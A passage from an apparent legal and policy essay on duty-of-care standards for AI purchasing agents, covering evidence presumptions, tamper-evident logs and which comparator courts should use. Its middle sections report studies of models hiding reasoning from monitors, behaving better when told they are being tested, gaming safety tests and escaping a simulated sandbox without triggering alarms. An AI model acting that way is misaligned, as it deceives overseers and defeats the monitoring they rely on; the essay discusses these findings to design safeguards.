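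The principal could then defeat the presumption by showing that the list left out an obviously important fact, that the agent ignored a warning, or that the service had a hidden interest in the supplier. The principal could also use the error rate across many orders. In the earlier example, an order that passed a 90% reliable check still had about a 1.1% chance of relying on an outdated specification, so a thousand such orders should produce about 11 errors. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is below 1 in 100,000, so 30 errors would be good evidence that the process didn't work as described. But a single database fault could cause all 30, so the court would need to ask whether they had a common cause.

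In the example of the two-day-old specification, the presumption would protect the service, but it wouldn't protect a service whose agent ignored an available database or whose managers had disabled lookups. Businesses could already write these rules into their contracts, but a statutory default would spare small companies the negotiation.

### What logs can prove

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works relevant to tracing what AI agents do, and distinguishes information that influenced a decision from information that supports it. A false memory can cause an action without justifying it. An agent can also open a specification that supports its order but place the order for some other reason.

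A complete log is better evidence of carelessness than of care. If an agent orders a part and the log shows that it never looked up the current specification, it had no adequate basis for the order, even if the part fit. If the log shows a lookup, the agent may still have ignored the result. Rerunning the case with a different specification can help show whether the agent used what it found, but only while the deployer still has access to the same version of the model. Developers retire models, so this test may no longer be possible by the time of a trial.

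Someone may also alter a log. To make this detectable, software can include in each entry a fingerprint computed from the previous entry. If someone changes Tuesday's entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. To hide the change, they have to recompute every later fingerprint, and anyone who kept a copy of Friday's can see that it has changed. This method can't detect events that nobody logged or entries that were false when written. Wang and colleagues found that researchers seldom report such protection. Blycha and colleagues propose that both companies in a transaction keep records, so that neither has sole control of the evidence.

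Even honest records can become a formality, as critics of *Van Gorkom* said of the paperwork that boards buy. Montagnani and Passador expect the same danger from the AI Act's documentation requirements. The danger may be greater with agents, because software can write thousands of flawless justifications at almost no cost. A company can test for this by counting how often a check changes what the agent does. If an agent rereads specifications before 10,000 orders, finds that 400 specifications have changed since its last copy, and never alters an order as a result, the lookups were probably a formality.

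The record should contain observations, not the model's account of its reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives details of the tests. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. A model can therefore do a lot of reasoning that never appears in its text. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models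 do it in ordinary use.

O'Keefe and Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI companies shouldn't sacrifice scrutiny for capability. Under the draft standard, a developer whose model writes down less of its reasoning would have more reason to provide reliable logs of the model's actions.

### Agents that suspect a test

A regulator or cautious customer who tests an agent before trusting it with orders may not see how it would normally behave, because some models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment that tempted it to cheat, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut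 in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These are tentative results from a couple of days' work on a single environment. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

This makes a good test result weak evidence about ordinary work, though it doesn't show that a purchasing agent would read specifications in a test and skip them in real orders. The deployer should therefore examine real orders as well. Software can check every order for the required lookups. People then need to review only a sample, to judge whether the list of facts was right and whether the agent understood what it read. If 5% of orders have either fault, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

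Deployers also have to consider that an agent might actively evade monitoring. In another of the institute's tests, a monitor examined a model's actions but not its reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, when Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to leave the weakest simulated sandbox, it succeeded without triggering an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The institute used a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the model refused to try in 64% of runs. An evidence record also consists mainly of actions, so it might not expose an agent trying to deceive its principal.

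Mistakes are easier to prevent than deception. Ordering software that rejects any order that relies on expired facts works whether or not the agent thinks someone is watching, as long as the agent can't change the software or its log.

### Which comparator?

A standard that refers to reasonable care has to specify whose care it means. Yao avoids this question by asking whether the developer built certain features, but a court has to answer it when deciding whether an inquiry was thorough enough.

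The care expected of a human buyer is a sensible minimum, since a company shouldn't be able to lower its duty of care by switching to software. But that standard alone would let an agent skip some checks that it can easily make. Suppose a buyer takes ten minutes, at a cost of $10, to compare a specification with the order. With the same figures as before, rereading the specification is worth the cost only if the buyer last read it more than about three hours ago. For an agent that pays two cents, rereading is worth the cost after 20 seconds. An agent that reads the specification at nine and orders at eleven has therefore skipped a worthwhile check, even though a human buyer who did the same would have been careful. Human buyers also hear things that an agent can't, such as a remark over lunch that the engineers are about to revise a part. The deployer should find another way to get such news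 to the agent.

Comparing the agent with similar agents would be fairer to developers, because it wouldn't require more than current technology can deliver. But it could also set a very low standard, since even the most careful agent in Lin and colleagues' tests often acted before it had all the evidence. Learned Hand's warning that a whole trade may lag behind applies here, particularly when many of the agents run on the same few models.

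Comparing an agent with the best one available is too demanding as a general standard. Developers release new models every few months, so a deployer that chose the best one in March could count as careless by June. There may also be no single best agent, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were each better at a different half of the paired tests.

A court would do better to compare inquiries than agents. It would ask which checks were worth the time and expense, given the tools a reasonable deployer could have used when the agent acted, and it would require at least as much checking as a careful human would have done. Other agents would serve as evidence of what was practical. If a competing service at a similar price rereads the specification before every order, that shows the check is feasible, just as the working radios on other tugs showed that a master could get the forecast.
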